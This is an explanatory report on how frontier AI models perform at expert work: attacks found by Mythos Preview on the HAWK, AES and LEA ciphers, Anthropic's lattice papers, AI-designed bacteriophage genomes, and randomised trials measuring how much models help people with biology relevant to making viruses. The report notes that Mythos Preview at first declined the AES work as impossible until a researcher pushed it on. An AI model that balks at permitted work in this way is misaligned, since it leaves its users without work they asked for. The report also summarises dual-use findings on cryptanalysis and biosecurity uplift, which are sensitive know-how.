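HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for proving that a message or website is authentic. Its designers wanted it to resist attacks by quantum computers, which could break most signature schemes in use today if they become large enough. HAWK had survived two years and two rounds of expert review in a competition run by NIST, which sets US encryption standards. Mythos Preview improved on the best known attack after about 60 hours of work.

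Cryptographers had expected an attack on the smallest version of HAWK to take about 2^64 steps. The new attack takes about 2^38, or 67 million times fewer. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, but they would need keys twice as long to regain their intended strength. Short keys were one of HAWK's main attractions. HAWK's designers withdrew it from the competition, according to the security company Keyfactor. Because they had good reason to look for a mistake in the attack, their withdrawal is better confirmation that it works than Anthropic's own account.

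Human researchers had already proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry in HAWK's mathematics would make an attack possible, but they didn't know whether an attacker could find such a symmetry. Mythos Preview found one. People have made similar discoveries, such as when they found that SIKE, a candidate in an earlier NIST competition, could be broken in an hour on a laptop. The attack on HAWK therefore shows that a model can find a weakness that a group of expert reviewers missed, which other human experts sometimes do too.

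The second target was AES, which NIST adopted in 2001 and which has received more scrutiny than almost any other encryption method. The version that Mythos Preview studied scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers often attack shortened versions to learn how much safety margin the full version has. Mythos Preview found an attack on seven rounds that is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. The attack doesn't work on the full ten-round version. Even against seven rounds, nobody could carry it out, because the attacker would need the encrypted forms of 2^105 chosen messages.

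The model has had other successes besides these two, which makes luck a less likely explanation. One is an attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, an encryption method designed for small devices. The best earlier attack needed about 2^86 steps, while the new one runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. Anthropic reports improvements of less than tenfold on three other methods.

### How much help Mythos Preview had

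The Anthropic researcher who supervised the HAWK work knew theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert on this kind of encryption. The researcher mostly gave advice on managing the project, such as how to keep track of ideas. Several copies of the model worked together. One dismissed the crucial idea as infeasible, another found a way to make it work, and after exchanging messages they agreed that the attack was sound.

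Mythos Preview at first declined to work on AES because it considered the problem impossible. A researcher had to tell it to look for new ideas, and later suggested the seven-round target. Over the next three days, the researcher sent three more substantive messages, which included no mathematics and told the model to stop looking for easy attacks, keep the same target and aim for something worth publishing.

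The central idea came from the model, while people chose the problem and supplied much of the persistence. A supervisor does much the same for a doctoral student, but these people had no expert knowledge of the field. Without supervision, the model might well have stopped too soon.

People also did most of the checking. Mythos Preview took about a week to develop the AES attack, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. They weren't cryptographers and had to learn the field as they went, so specialists would probably have been faster. The HAWK attack was much easier to check because researchers could run it on a computer from start to finish.

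Each result cost about $100,000 in computing at Anthropic's prices. At the $60 an hour that Lin and colleagues gave for a security professional, that would pay for about 1,670 hours, or 42 weeks of full-time work. A leading cryptographer would cost more, but the model's advantage here was speed more than price. Anthropic concludes that Claude can do cryptographic research "at the level of top experts". The HAWK result supports this for at least one problem, though one would also expect a top expert to choose good problems and recognise when they are worth pursuing.

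### The lattice papers of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography containing results it attributes to unreleased Claude models. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Some lattice problems, such as finding the grid point closest to a given position, seem to be very hard even for quantum computers, so cryptographers have based new encryption methods on them.

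Two of these methods, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, are already NIST standards. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and most web servers and browsers support it (Ryan, 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, written for the security company Trail of Bits). ML-DSA produces digital signatures. Both use structured lattices, which have extra algebraic patterns that make encryption more efficient. Until now, the most practical attacks had ignored these patterns.

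Anthropic's main paper describes a way for a quantum computer to exploit the structure. If n is the size of each structured part of the lattice and the number of parts stays fixed, the method takes n^(O(log n)) steps, where the exponent is log n times some constant. That number grows far more slowly than in an exponential attack, but a large constant can still make the method useless at practical sizes.

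The table illustrates this with invented constants. The older attack takes 2^(n/2) steps and the new one takes 2^(32 × (log₂ n)²).

| Size n | Older attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^128 steps | 2^2,048 steps |
| 4,096 | 2^2,048 steps | 2^4,608 steps |
| 16,384 | 2^8,192 steps | 2^6,272 steps |
| 65,536 | 2^32,768 steps | 2^8,192 steps |

In this example, the new attack is much worse than the older one at small sizes and overtakes it somewhere between 4,096 and 16,384. ML-KEM and ML-DSA always use a size of 256. Their stronger versions add structured parts of the same size, so they get no closer to the sizes where the new attack would do better.

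#### The cryptographers' verdict

Two weeks before publication, Anthropic shared its results with several members of CIRG, a group of 21 cryptographers according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. These members concluded that the attack needs vastly more computation than the best known attacks on the two standards, which are themselves far from feasible. Even against the smallest versions of the standards, it needs far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. In NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), three other reviewers said the attack was completely impractical because the quantum computer would need more atoms than the observable universe contains.

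Anthropic tried to turn the method into a practical threat and failed, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). But the company says the result lowers its long-term confidence in structured lattices, while the other three papers raise its confidence in unstructured ones. CIRG expects improvements to the attack soon, but doesn't know whether they will make the standards easier to break. It recommends that organisations keep moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the older methods with far fewer resources. NIST (2026) remains confident in its standards.

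The result matters as evidence of what models can do, even though the cryptocurrency executive's view quoted in the title of The Block's article is reasonable for someone worried about their bank account. One of the reviewers told NPR that the result was a surprise "as a theoretical matter". If specialists found the idea surprising, the model probably did more than work through steps any of them could have taken.

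#### Whether the proof is right

Experts have made mistaken claims about the same mathematics. In 2024 a paper described a quantum attack on lattice cryptography, and eight days later two researchers independently found a fatal error in it (Schneier on Security, *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis*, 2024). In July 2026 Daniel Simon, a pioneer of quantum computing, released a draft that, if correct, would also have threatened the new standards. Other researchers refuted it in about two weeks, according to Keyfactor.

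Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports that Anthropic published its main claims together with a version in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. This makes an undetected slip like the one on page 37 much less likely. But Knodel (2026) points out in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that a verified proof doesn't necessarily have the security implications people attribute to it. Somebody still has to check that the formal statement describes the encryption method in question. Nobody can test the attack either, because the quantum computer it requires doesn't exist. Ryan made this point to the *Wall Street Journal*, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*.

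### Discoveries that the companies have not published

Two days after the lattice papers, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Office of the National Cyber Director issued a joint warning that many readers took to be about the same research. They said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography "currently in use", but that these discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to it. The agencies reached this view together with the companies involved, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*.

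The warning is probably about a different discovery from the one Anthropic had published. A US official told the *Wall Street Journal* that it was, in a report Hindustan Times carried as *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The official didn't say which companies had made the disclosures. According to Sabin (2026), in *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption*, the NSA didn't name the companies or the encryption methods, or say whether the private disclosures go beyond what is already public.

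| | Anthropic's lattice result | The discoveries in the agencies' warning |
|---|---|---|
| Date made public | 30 November 2026 | 2 December 2026, without details |
| Who made them | Unreleased Claude models, according to Anthropic | More than one AI company, not named |
| What they affect | The mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA | Some cryptography in use, not named |
| Who assessed them | Independent cryptographers and NIST | The agencies and the companies |
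| Threat today | No practical effect | No "immediate and widespread threat" |

On the same day, the NSA urged the operators of classified and military networks to move faster to quantum-resistant encryption. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds: AI firms disclosed 'recent discoveries' on cryptography*, report that its guidance leaves the lattice-based standards unchanged and tells operators to remove several older methods, including some that protect websites. The NSA would be unlikely to send operators towards the standards if the undisclosed discoveries had weakened them, so the discoveries seem more likely to affect an older method. But the guidance doesn't say that anyone has broken the older methods, and none of them are approved for US national security systems anyway.

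"No immediate and widespread threat" is also a weaker assurance than "no practical effect". It could be true even if there were a serious weakness in a rarely used system, or an attack that is still too expensive for most people. The NSA called the discoveries, together with progress in quantum computing, a "significant threat", as CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports. Spies may already be storing encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, so even a weakness that nobody can exploit yet gives organisations a reason to upgrade.

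The undisclosed discoveries are, for now, weak evidence that models exceed experts, because outsiders can't tell how new they are, how much of the work people did, or whether they are correct. Keeping them secret may be right if the flaws are dangerous, but then outsiders may be least able to assess the most important discoveries.

### Working virus genomes

In biology, the clearest example of something new comes from specialised models. Scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used two genome language models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to compose complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. These models work on DNA sequences much as a chatbot works on text. Sixteen of the designs became bacteriophages that infected and killed *E. coli*, and the researchers said it was the first time generative AI had helped compose a complete, functional genome, according to Hindustan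 Times.

A genome works only if its genes produce the right parts in suitable amounts, and one bad mistake can make the whole genome fail. The experiment tested all of this at once and didn't depend on anyone grading written answers, so its result is harder to dismiss than a high score on a virology test.

It is less clear how the models compare with human experts. The designs were new, but an expert team may never have seriously attempted the same task. Sixteen successes would also be stronger evidence of the models' ability if the scientists tried twenty designs than if they tried several hundred. The scientists chose the task and ran the experiments. Evo is also not a general-purpose frontier model, so the result doesn't show that Claude or GPT could do the same. Bacteriophages have very small genomes compared with those of bacteria or animals, and the experiment doesn't show whether AI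 could design a virus dangerous to people.

In August 2026, Anthropic made a broader claim about Claude Fable 5, one of its general-purpose models. It said the model could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and give operational support on others, and gave this as its reason for restricting the model's answers on biology. Anthropic's "some" could mean many tasks or very few, and succeeding at a set task is not the same as making a discovery.

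### Sharing unpublished findings with a model

Even when a discovery in biology is real, it can be hard to say who made it. Suppose a laboratory has studied a group of proteins for years and gives a model its unpublished results. The model then proposes a function for the proteins that nobody has reported, and experiments confirm it.

If the laboratory's results already contained the essential facts, the model's part would be closer to analysis than discovery, but it might deserve more of the credit if they supplied only background. The experiments can't show which is true, because the proteins would behave the same way whoever worked out their function first. A dated record of what the laboratory told the model, and what it then proposed, would be much more useful.

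Anthropic published a similar record for AES, with the prompts its researcher sent and the reasoning the model wrote in the session where it found the central idea. Readers can see what people contributed, although the record comes from the company that sells the model.

### How the speed of checking changes the gap

The easier it is to check an idea, the less it matters how many bad ideas come before a good one. Suppose one in 1,000 of a model's ideas is right, and it can produce ideas as fast as it can check them. An expert has better judgement, so one in 20 of her ideas is right, but she needs half a day to think of each one.

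If a computer can check an idea in one minute, the model needs about 17 hours on average to find a good one, while the expert needs ten working days. If the check is instead a laboratory experiment that takes three weeks, and the laboratory can test 20 ideas at a time, the expert is much faster than the model, even though neither's ability has changed. Once she has her 20 ideas, she needs one round of experiments on average, while the model needs 50 rounds, which take almost three years.

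These numbers are invented, but real discoveries differ in the same way. To test the attack on LEA, researchers can choose a random key and see whether the attack recovers it within a few hours. Exploits are also quick to test. To test the bacteriophages, the scientists had to make the DNA and see whether the viruses killed bacteria.

Some results in software and mathematics are slow to check. Two researchers spent a month on the AES attack, longer than the model took to find it. Lean can check a finished proof quickly, but someone first has to write it in a form that Lean accepts. A computer can confirm that a program crashes more easily than it can judge whether the crash matters to the program's users, and XBOW found Mythos Preview weakest at this kind of judgement.

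Models' lead probably looks larger in software and parts of mathematics than in biology partly because they can test many more ideas in those fields. The small number of confirmed discoveries in biology may only mean that most of the models' ideas have not yet been tested experimentally, so it doesn't show that their ideas about biology are worse.

Faster analysis does little to shorten that wait. In October 2026 OpenAI and its research partners used about 2,000 agents to interpret existing data from roughly 8 million mouse brain cells, looking for clues about Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease. The agents finished in 32 minutes, Hindustan Times reports. Testing whether a clue leads to the cause of either disease would require new experiments, which would probably take years.

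## Trials of people doing biology with a model's help

People still do most laboratory experiments, so how useful a model is in biology depends partly on who uses it. Uplift trials therefore compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet.

### How an uplift trial works

If volunteers could choose whether to use a model, the most motivated ones might choose it and then do better because of their motivation. Random assignment avoids this because differences in motivation, skill and background tend to even out between the groups. The internet-only group is the control, and its results show how many people would have succeeded without the model.

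Careful researchers choose one main measure, the primary endpoint, and register it publicly before the trial starts. If they compared the groups on 20 unrelated measures and the model affected none of them, they would still expect about one to look statistically significant by chance. They also blind the graders by hiding which group each piece of work came from. The participants still know whether they have a model, and may try harder or give up sooner because of it.

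A benchmark measures how well a model answers questions that experts have written clearly. According to METR (2026), an uplift trial measures the combined effect of the model's maximum capability and the participants' ability to use it. A participant may leave out a fact the model needed, misread a good answer or believe a bad one. A model can therefore score much higher than its predecessor on a benchmark without making its users any more successful.

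### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology tasks done on a computer. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, with models for one task and without them for the next. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, usually did one longer task each, either with or without models. Participants could consult several models from mid-2025.

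The paper reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. This number is an odds ratio. If p₁ is the chance of a correct answer with a model and p₀ the chance without one, then:

odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

Novices without models were right about 5% of the time, which means odds of 0.053. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or an accuracy of 18%, close to the just over 17% that Zhang and colleagues report. Accuracy therefore rose to about three and a half times its starting level. The odds ratio and the rise in accuracy differ more on easier tests. If novices had started at 50%, the same odds ratio would have taken them to 81%, only 1.6 times their starting accuracy.

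Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. On the VCT, the virology test on which o3 outscored most specialists, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without, while virologists averaged 22.2%. On SecureBio's test about dangerous human pathogens, novices scored 41.3% with models and 10.4% without, while experts scored 31.0%. The exception was a test of general laboratory methods, on which experts scored 32.5% and novices with models scored 25.3%.

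The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and couldn't use models or ask colleagues, so the comparison is between novices with models and experts without them. Experts with the same models might again have been well ahead of the novices.

Models didn't help on a long virology design task, where novices scored 58.2% without them and 53.4% with them. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the published paper that the task was based on, and they suspect this removed much of the advantage a model would normally give, because participants didn't have to search for the paper.

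### How people can lower a model's score

Models working alone often did better than the novices who were using them. On the test of general laboratory methods, models alone scored 49.2%, almost twice the score of novices with models. On LAB-Bench, models alone scored 60.5%, against 42.2% for novices with models.

A simple formula shows how this can happen. Suppose a model is right with probability a. Its user changes a right answer to a wrong one with probability r, and fixes a wrong answer with probability f. The chance that the final answer is right is then:

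a(1 − r) + (1 − a)f

A user who fixes a share f of the model's wrong answers and spoils a share r of its right ones improves on the model's accuracy, a, only if (1 − a)f is larger than ar. If the model is right half the time, f has to be larger than r. If it is right 90% of the time, f has to be more than nine times as large as r, which someone who knows little about the subject can rarely manage. If the model is right half the time and the user spoils half of the right answers and fixes 5% of the wrong ones, the final score is 27.5%. These values are invented, but the result is close to what the novices scored on the VCT.

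The VCT's all-or-nothing marking makes it even easier to spoil an answer, since a user who changes one correct judgement loses all the credit.

Among participants with models, 83% tried to verify what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Checking an unreliable source is sensible, but it requires knowledge that novices don't have. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. But deferring only works when the model is usually right, and people can't always know whether it is.

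Some of the loss probably occurred before the models answered. When Zhang and colleagues tested models alone on the multiple-choice questions, they gave the models each question in full, but a person may summarise the question, leave out a detail that seems unimportant, or ask one of the weaker models.

Using a model also made people more confident. Participants with models who said they were 100% sure of an answer were right about 45% of the time, compared with 35% for equally sure participants without models. In a laboratory, someone who is that sure of a wrong answer could waste weeks on it.

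On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that working back and forth with a model helps more on open-ended questions. They stopped collecting data on the exam early because a few participants had found its questions online, so this result is weaker evidence than the others.

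### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest trial in a wet lab took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use models before learning their group. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

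Participants came to the laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had all the equipment they needed but no protocols or teacher, and had to pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The five tasks resembled parts of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus that can't reproduce by itself.

The primary endpoint was completing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, gives the results for each task.

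| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, although the one for growing cells came close. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with models and 63% of those without succeeded at growing cells, a significant difference. But this comparison excludes people who dropped out, and models may have affected who stayed. People with models also succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier than those without.

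Scientists assessed samples from both groups mixed together under code names, and only two couriers knew who had which tools. This blinding mattered because, after the last session, Hong and colleagues lowered the amount of virus needed for success, as the original target didn't suit the conditions of the experiment. They made the change before learning how each group had done, so readers have less reason to suspect that they chose the new target to favour one of them.

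### What the trial can and can't rule out

Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group would complete the core tasks. So few people in either group succeeded that the trial was much less able to detect a difference between them. The model group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so models could have reduced success by three quarters or more than doubled it.

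The paper estimates that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Under a standard sample-size formula, researchers would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%. A trial with easier tasks would need fewer people, because a larger share would succeed.

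Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical analysis that allows for differences between tasks and between people. It estimates that using an AI model makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. On that estimate, if 12% of novices completed a task without an AI model, 17% would complete it with one. The analysis gives an 85.5% probability that AI models help at all. It is the best summary of the trial's results, but it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would be, because the researchers chose it after seeing the low completion rates. It suggests that a very large benefit from the models of mid-2025 is unlikely, but that a modest benefit is more likely than none.

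People with models also got further through the tasks. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, the completion rate was higher among people with models than among people without. These results are not independent, since someone who never starts a task also misses every later step, but they suggest that models helped people get started.

A trial like this also becomes outdated quickly. In RAND's hacking tests, agents from 2026 solved puzzles that almost no one using 2025 chatbots had solved. But the agents could do nearly all of the hacking work themselves, whereas people in the laboratory trial had to do everything by hand.

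### The pilot at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier trial with only ten participants, all employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States who had no laboratory experience. They were asked to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, a common procedure that took three days. Five could use the internet and OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, and five could use only the internet.

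On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model finished, compared with one of the five without it. If the two groups were equally able, a difference at least this large would occur 52% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test. After a second attempt, the paper reports four successes with the model and three without, but it describes only two successes in the control group. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so neither group's results show what people can do without expert help.

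The researchers' observations in the laboratory are more informative than the counts. In preparatory sessions, an earlier version of ChatGPT that could use video and sound kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. o1 didn't seem to have this problem, but users said that reading its very detailed answers slowed them down. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that studies like theirs should record in detail how people and models work together, because such studies will usually be too small for statistical tests.

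### Where the people with models went wrong

A low success rate could mean that participants couldn't carry out good advice, or that the advice was bad. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans tried to distinguish between these explanations in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND published in November 2026. They examined participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models, focusing on the DNA assembly task.

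Participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection and a suitable way to join them. This step needs no lab work, so a good model should be able to help a lot. Of the 60 people with models who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having asked for the right ones. Only 12 people then made the correct DNA, which seemed to show that most had failed in the lab.

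But many of the 56 had asked for several pieces, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore looked at what each person had used in their last attempt.

| Stage of the DNA task | People with models | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 | – |
| Requested any materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used the right pieces in their last attempt | 33 | 55% |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 | 88% |
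| Made the correct DNA | 12 | 41% |

Only the 29 people who chose workable pieces and a workable method could have succeeded in the lab, and 12 of them did. The hands-on success rate was 41%, not the 21% you get by dividing by the original 56. Of the 48 people who requested materials but never made the correct DNA, 31 had chosen pieces or a method that couldn't work, and the other 17 failed despite workable choices.

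If all 60 had made workable choices and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have made the correct DNA instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench, and some of those who chose wrongly might have made another mistake there. The 41% is also uncertain because it comes from only 29 people. Its exact 95% interval is about 24% to 61%.

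The reanalysis shows that the models' mistakes held people back, but it doesn't show how much uplift better advice would have produced. The internet group, who had no models, faced the same choices, and 18% of them made the correct DNA. To measure how much bad advice reduced the models' benefit, researchers would need to recode the internet group's choices in the same way. Using the original, more generous coding, Hong and colleagues found that people with models submitted their first requests sooner but asked for the right materials about as often as the internet group.

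#### Whether newer models would do better

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and give better answers to badly written questions. Both changes would help novices, who often don't know what information to include in a question. This is good reason to expect more uplift from newer models, and it weakens any argument that the 2025 result is a permanent limit.

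It doesn't measure uplift, though. Correct advice would have helped with the choices that stopped 31 people, but not necessarily with the hands-on problems that stopped another 17. Improvement in one task would also have a limited effect on the primary endpoint, which requires completing all three core tasks. One of those is producing the virus, and only 18% of the model group did so. Newer models might also help people produce the virus, but better advice on assembling DNA doesn't show that they would.

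Nobody seems to have published a wet-lab trial with 2026 models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, still relies on the 2025 trial for its evidence about laboratory work. Active Site plans to repeat the trial as models improve.

### How much of the barrier is tacit knowledge

Some biologists and biosecurity researchers think that the main obstacle for novices attempting difficult laboratory work is a lack of tacit knowledge. On this view, a model can explain a procedure perfectly without giving someone steady hands or the ability to see that cells are unhealthy. Others think that much of this knowledge can be put into words or pictures, but that earlier models weren't good enough to do it.

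The trial gives both sides some support. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult because it depends on sterile technique and judging cells by eye, skills that people traditionally learn from a mentor. More than half of the novices without models still succeeded. Assembling DNA went much worse, even though part of that task is done at a desk. If tacit knowledge had been the main barrier, the results should have been closer to the reverse.

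Yet both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single model. People may learn some techniques more easily by watching than by reading, which would explain why a model that writes fluent instructions adds little to free videos. Such knowledge is tacit in that it is hard to write down, but a novice can learn it without an experienced colleague. Better use of images might also help, since 40% of the people with models never uploaded one, although those who uploaded more images weren't more successful at growing cells. Neither were those who used the models more.

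Forecasters also agreed little about novices' abilities before the results came out. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for the Forecasting Research Institute (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

| Who made the forecast | Core tasks completed without models | Core tasks completed with models |
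|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the furthest off, and they overestimated how well the novices would do. People who have practised a skill for years may forget how hard it was to learn. This result is fairly weak because there were only 17 virologists, but it gives little support to the idea that specialists exaggerate how hard their work is for outsiders. After seeing the results, forecasters expected 7% of people with models to complete the core tasks in a repeat with 2026 models, rising to 11% in 2030. They made these forecasts before the reanalysis showed how much of the problem was bad advice.

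Automation could make some hands-on skills unnecessary. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of computer-based biology tasks for agents, describes an experiment in which OpenAI's o4-mini wrote and ran a protocol that assembled DNA on a laboratory robot. The robot moved the liquids, so nobody needed the skill to do it by hand. This was one procedure in an equipped laboratory, and many tasks, such as keeping cells healthy for weeks, involve more than moving liquids. Romero-Severson and colleagues point out that a test with expensive equipment is weak evidence of what someone could do alone without it.

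The 2025 trial left out other obstacles that experience helps with. Participants didn't have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials or combine the separate tasks into one project, and the DNA task was simpler than real ones. Novices who had to do everything themselves would therefore probably succeed less often. But participants had only eight weeks to learn, and a determined person could practise for much longer.

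### Biologists with doctorates

A trained biologist has less to learn from a model than a novice does, but is more likely to ask good questions and notice wrong answers. For its system card on Mythos Preview, Anthropic studied biologists who had doctorates but no experience with biological weapons. They had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA, but nobody carried out the protocols.

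Graders used a 96-point rubric that included 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail. Biologists with Mythos Preview averaged 64% of the available points, compared with 37% for those with only the internet, a statistically significant difference.

| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
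| Biologists with Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

The internet-only group in the Mythos Preview trial had six people. In an earlier Anthropic virology trial, which had a control group of 11, biologists with Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as those without it. The ratio for Mythos Preview was 1.73, even though its users made fewer critical mistakes. These ratios are unreliable for comparing the models, so the uplift didn't necessarily shrink. Each ratio depends on a different small group of people, and the earlier participants could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three.

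No one in either 2026 group wrote a complete protocol. The best protocols written with Mythos Preview and with Opus 4.6 each had two critical failures. An average of 4.3 failures across 18 critical points means participants got about 76% of the points right. If failures on each point were independent, only 0.7% of protocols would get all 18 right. Reducing the average to 1.8 failures, the level Anthropic considers notable, would raise that to 15%, so most protocols would still be unusable. Anthropic also notes a large gap between a perfect protocol and successful laboratory work, since the procedure is hard even for experts.

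The five protocols that Mythos Preview wrote alone ranked between the middle and about the top fifth of those people wrote with its help. Although these people were trained biologists, they don't seem to have added much to what the model could do alone, and neither did Zhang and colleagues' novices. Five runs are too few to show whether the biologists made the results slightly better or slightly worse.

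#### What experts noticed

Anthropic also asked more than a dozen specialists to probe Mythos Preview and rate how much it would help. The median rating was 2 out of 4, meaning that it gave specific, useful information and saved an expert meaningful time. Nobody gave it a 4. Several specialists independently said that the model helped most with the subjects they knew least about. One warned that this might be partly an illusion, because people are worse at spotting mistakes outside their own field.

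Mythos Preview tended to choose complicated approaches over simple ones and stated guesses as confidently as established facts. In another exercise, ten biologists with doctorates used the model to plan a catastrophic scenario. External graders found that it sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it. No plan was both likely to succeed and substantially improved by the model. All ten participants had the model, so there was no control group working without it.

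#### Later models

Anthropic's exercise with Mythos 5, released in June 2026, also had no group without a model. *The Rice Blast Experiment Buried in Fable 5's Safety Report* (2026) describes six teams, each with a biologist and a specialist in language models, who worked for 16 hours on defending a crop against disease. Some of the biologists specialised in plant diseases and others in general microbiology, so the exercise tested whether specialist knowledge still matters when everyone has the same model. Six teams are very few for such a test. Anthropic concluded from its wider evaluation that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

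In more recent results, reported by thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce reports written with Mythos 5.2 if they didn't have the model, compared with 8.4 days for reports written with Opus 5.5. Participants had 16 hours, or about two working days, so if the graders were right, Mythos 5.2 saved its users a great deal of time. But none of the reports scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how new its ideas were and cited research that had little to do with the problem.

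In two of the exercises, participants said in 27 of 32 responses that the task would have been impossible in the time without the model, but they never tried it that way. The 2025 laboratory trial gives reason to be careful with such opinions. Over its eight weeks, the people without models became more convinced that models would have helped them, while the people with models came to think less of the models' help. A control group would show how much of the work biologists can do in 16 hours on their own.

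### Skilled people in a laboratory

Biologists have often worked with AI systems on real research, but there appears to be no published randomised trial of skilled people doing wet lab work with and without a frontier model. This gap is significant because skilled people can already do the hands-on work, so good advice might help them more than it helps novices, who may fail at the bench even with it. But it might help them less, because they already know much of it.

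METR expects trials with experts to be considerably harder to run than the one with novices. Experts are harder to recruit, and researchers would have to decide what counts as success when a team is trying to do something new instead of following a known procedure. Dual-use work would also need stricter oversight.

Money is a smaller obstacle. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, compared with METR's estimates of $0.4 million for the VCT benchmark and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. It also took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so they can't run a trial like this for each one. METR suggests running one about every six months to check whether the quicker benchmarks still predict what people can do. Several models could share a trial, because adding another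 costs little once the participants are there.

In an outside review of Anthropic's biological risk assessment for Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR asked the company to expand its tests with people and to have third parties run independent assessments. Larger control groups would be a good first step, because with six people in a group, one unusually good or bad biologist can shift the average enough to change the apparent uplift.

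## What expert-level hacking ability gives to attackers and defenders

Researchers can't randomly assign criminals to use a model, as they can with students, so evidence of how much models help hackers comes from attacks that victims, AI companies or investigators noticed. There is no control group, but these attacks can still show which of three possible kinds of harm has appeared so far. Models could let more people attack, let each skilled attacker attack more often, or enable attacks that nobody could mount before.

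A rough formula shows how these fit together:

successful attacks = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds

Suppose 100 attackers make ten attempts each and 5% of the attempts succeed. That is 50 successful attacks. If AI lets each attacker make five times as many attempts, the total rises to 250, even if the model is no better at hacking than the person using it. If organisations then improved their defences enough to cut the success rate to 1%, the total would fall back to 50. An entirely new kind of attack could raise the success rate or increase the damage from each successful attack, though this calculation doesn't include damage.

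### The espionage campaign of 2025

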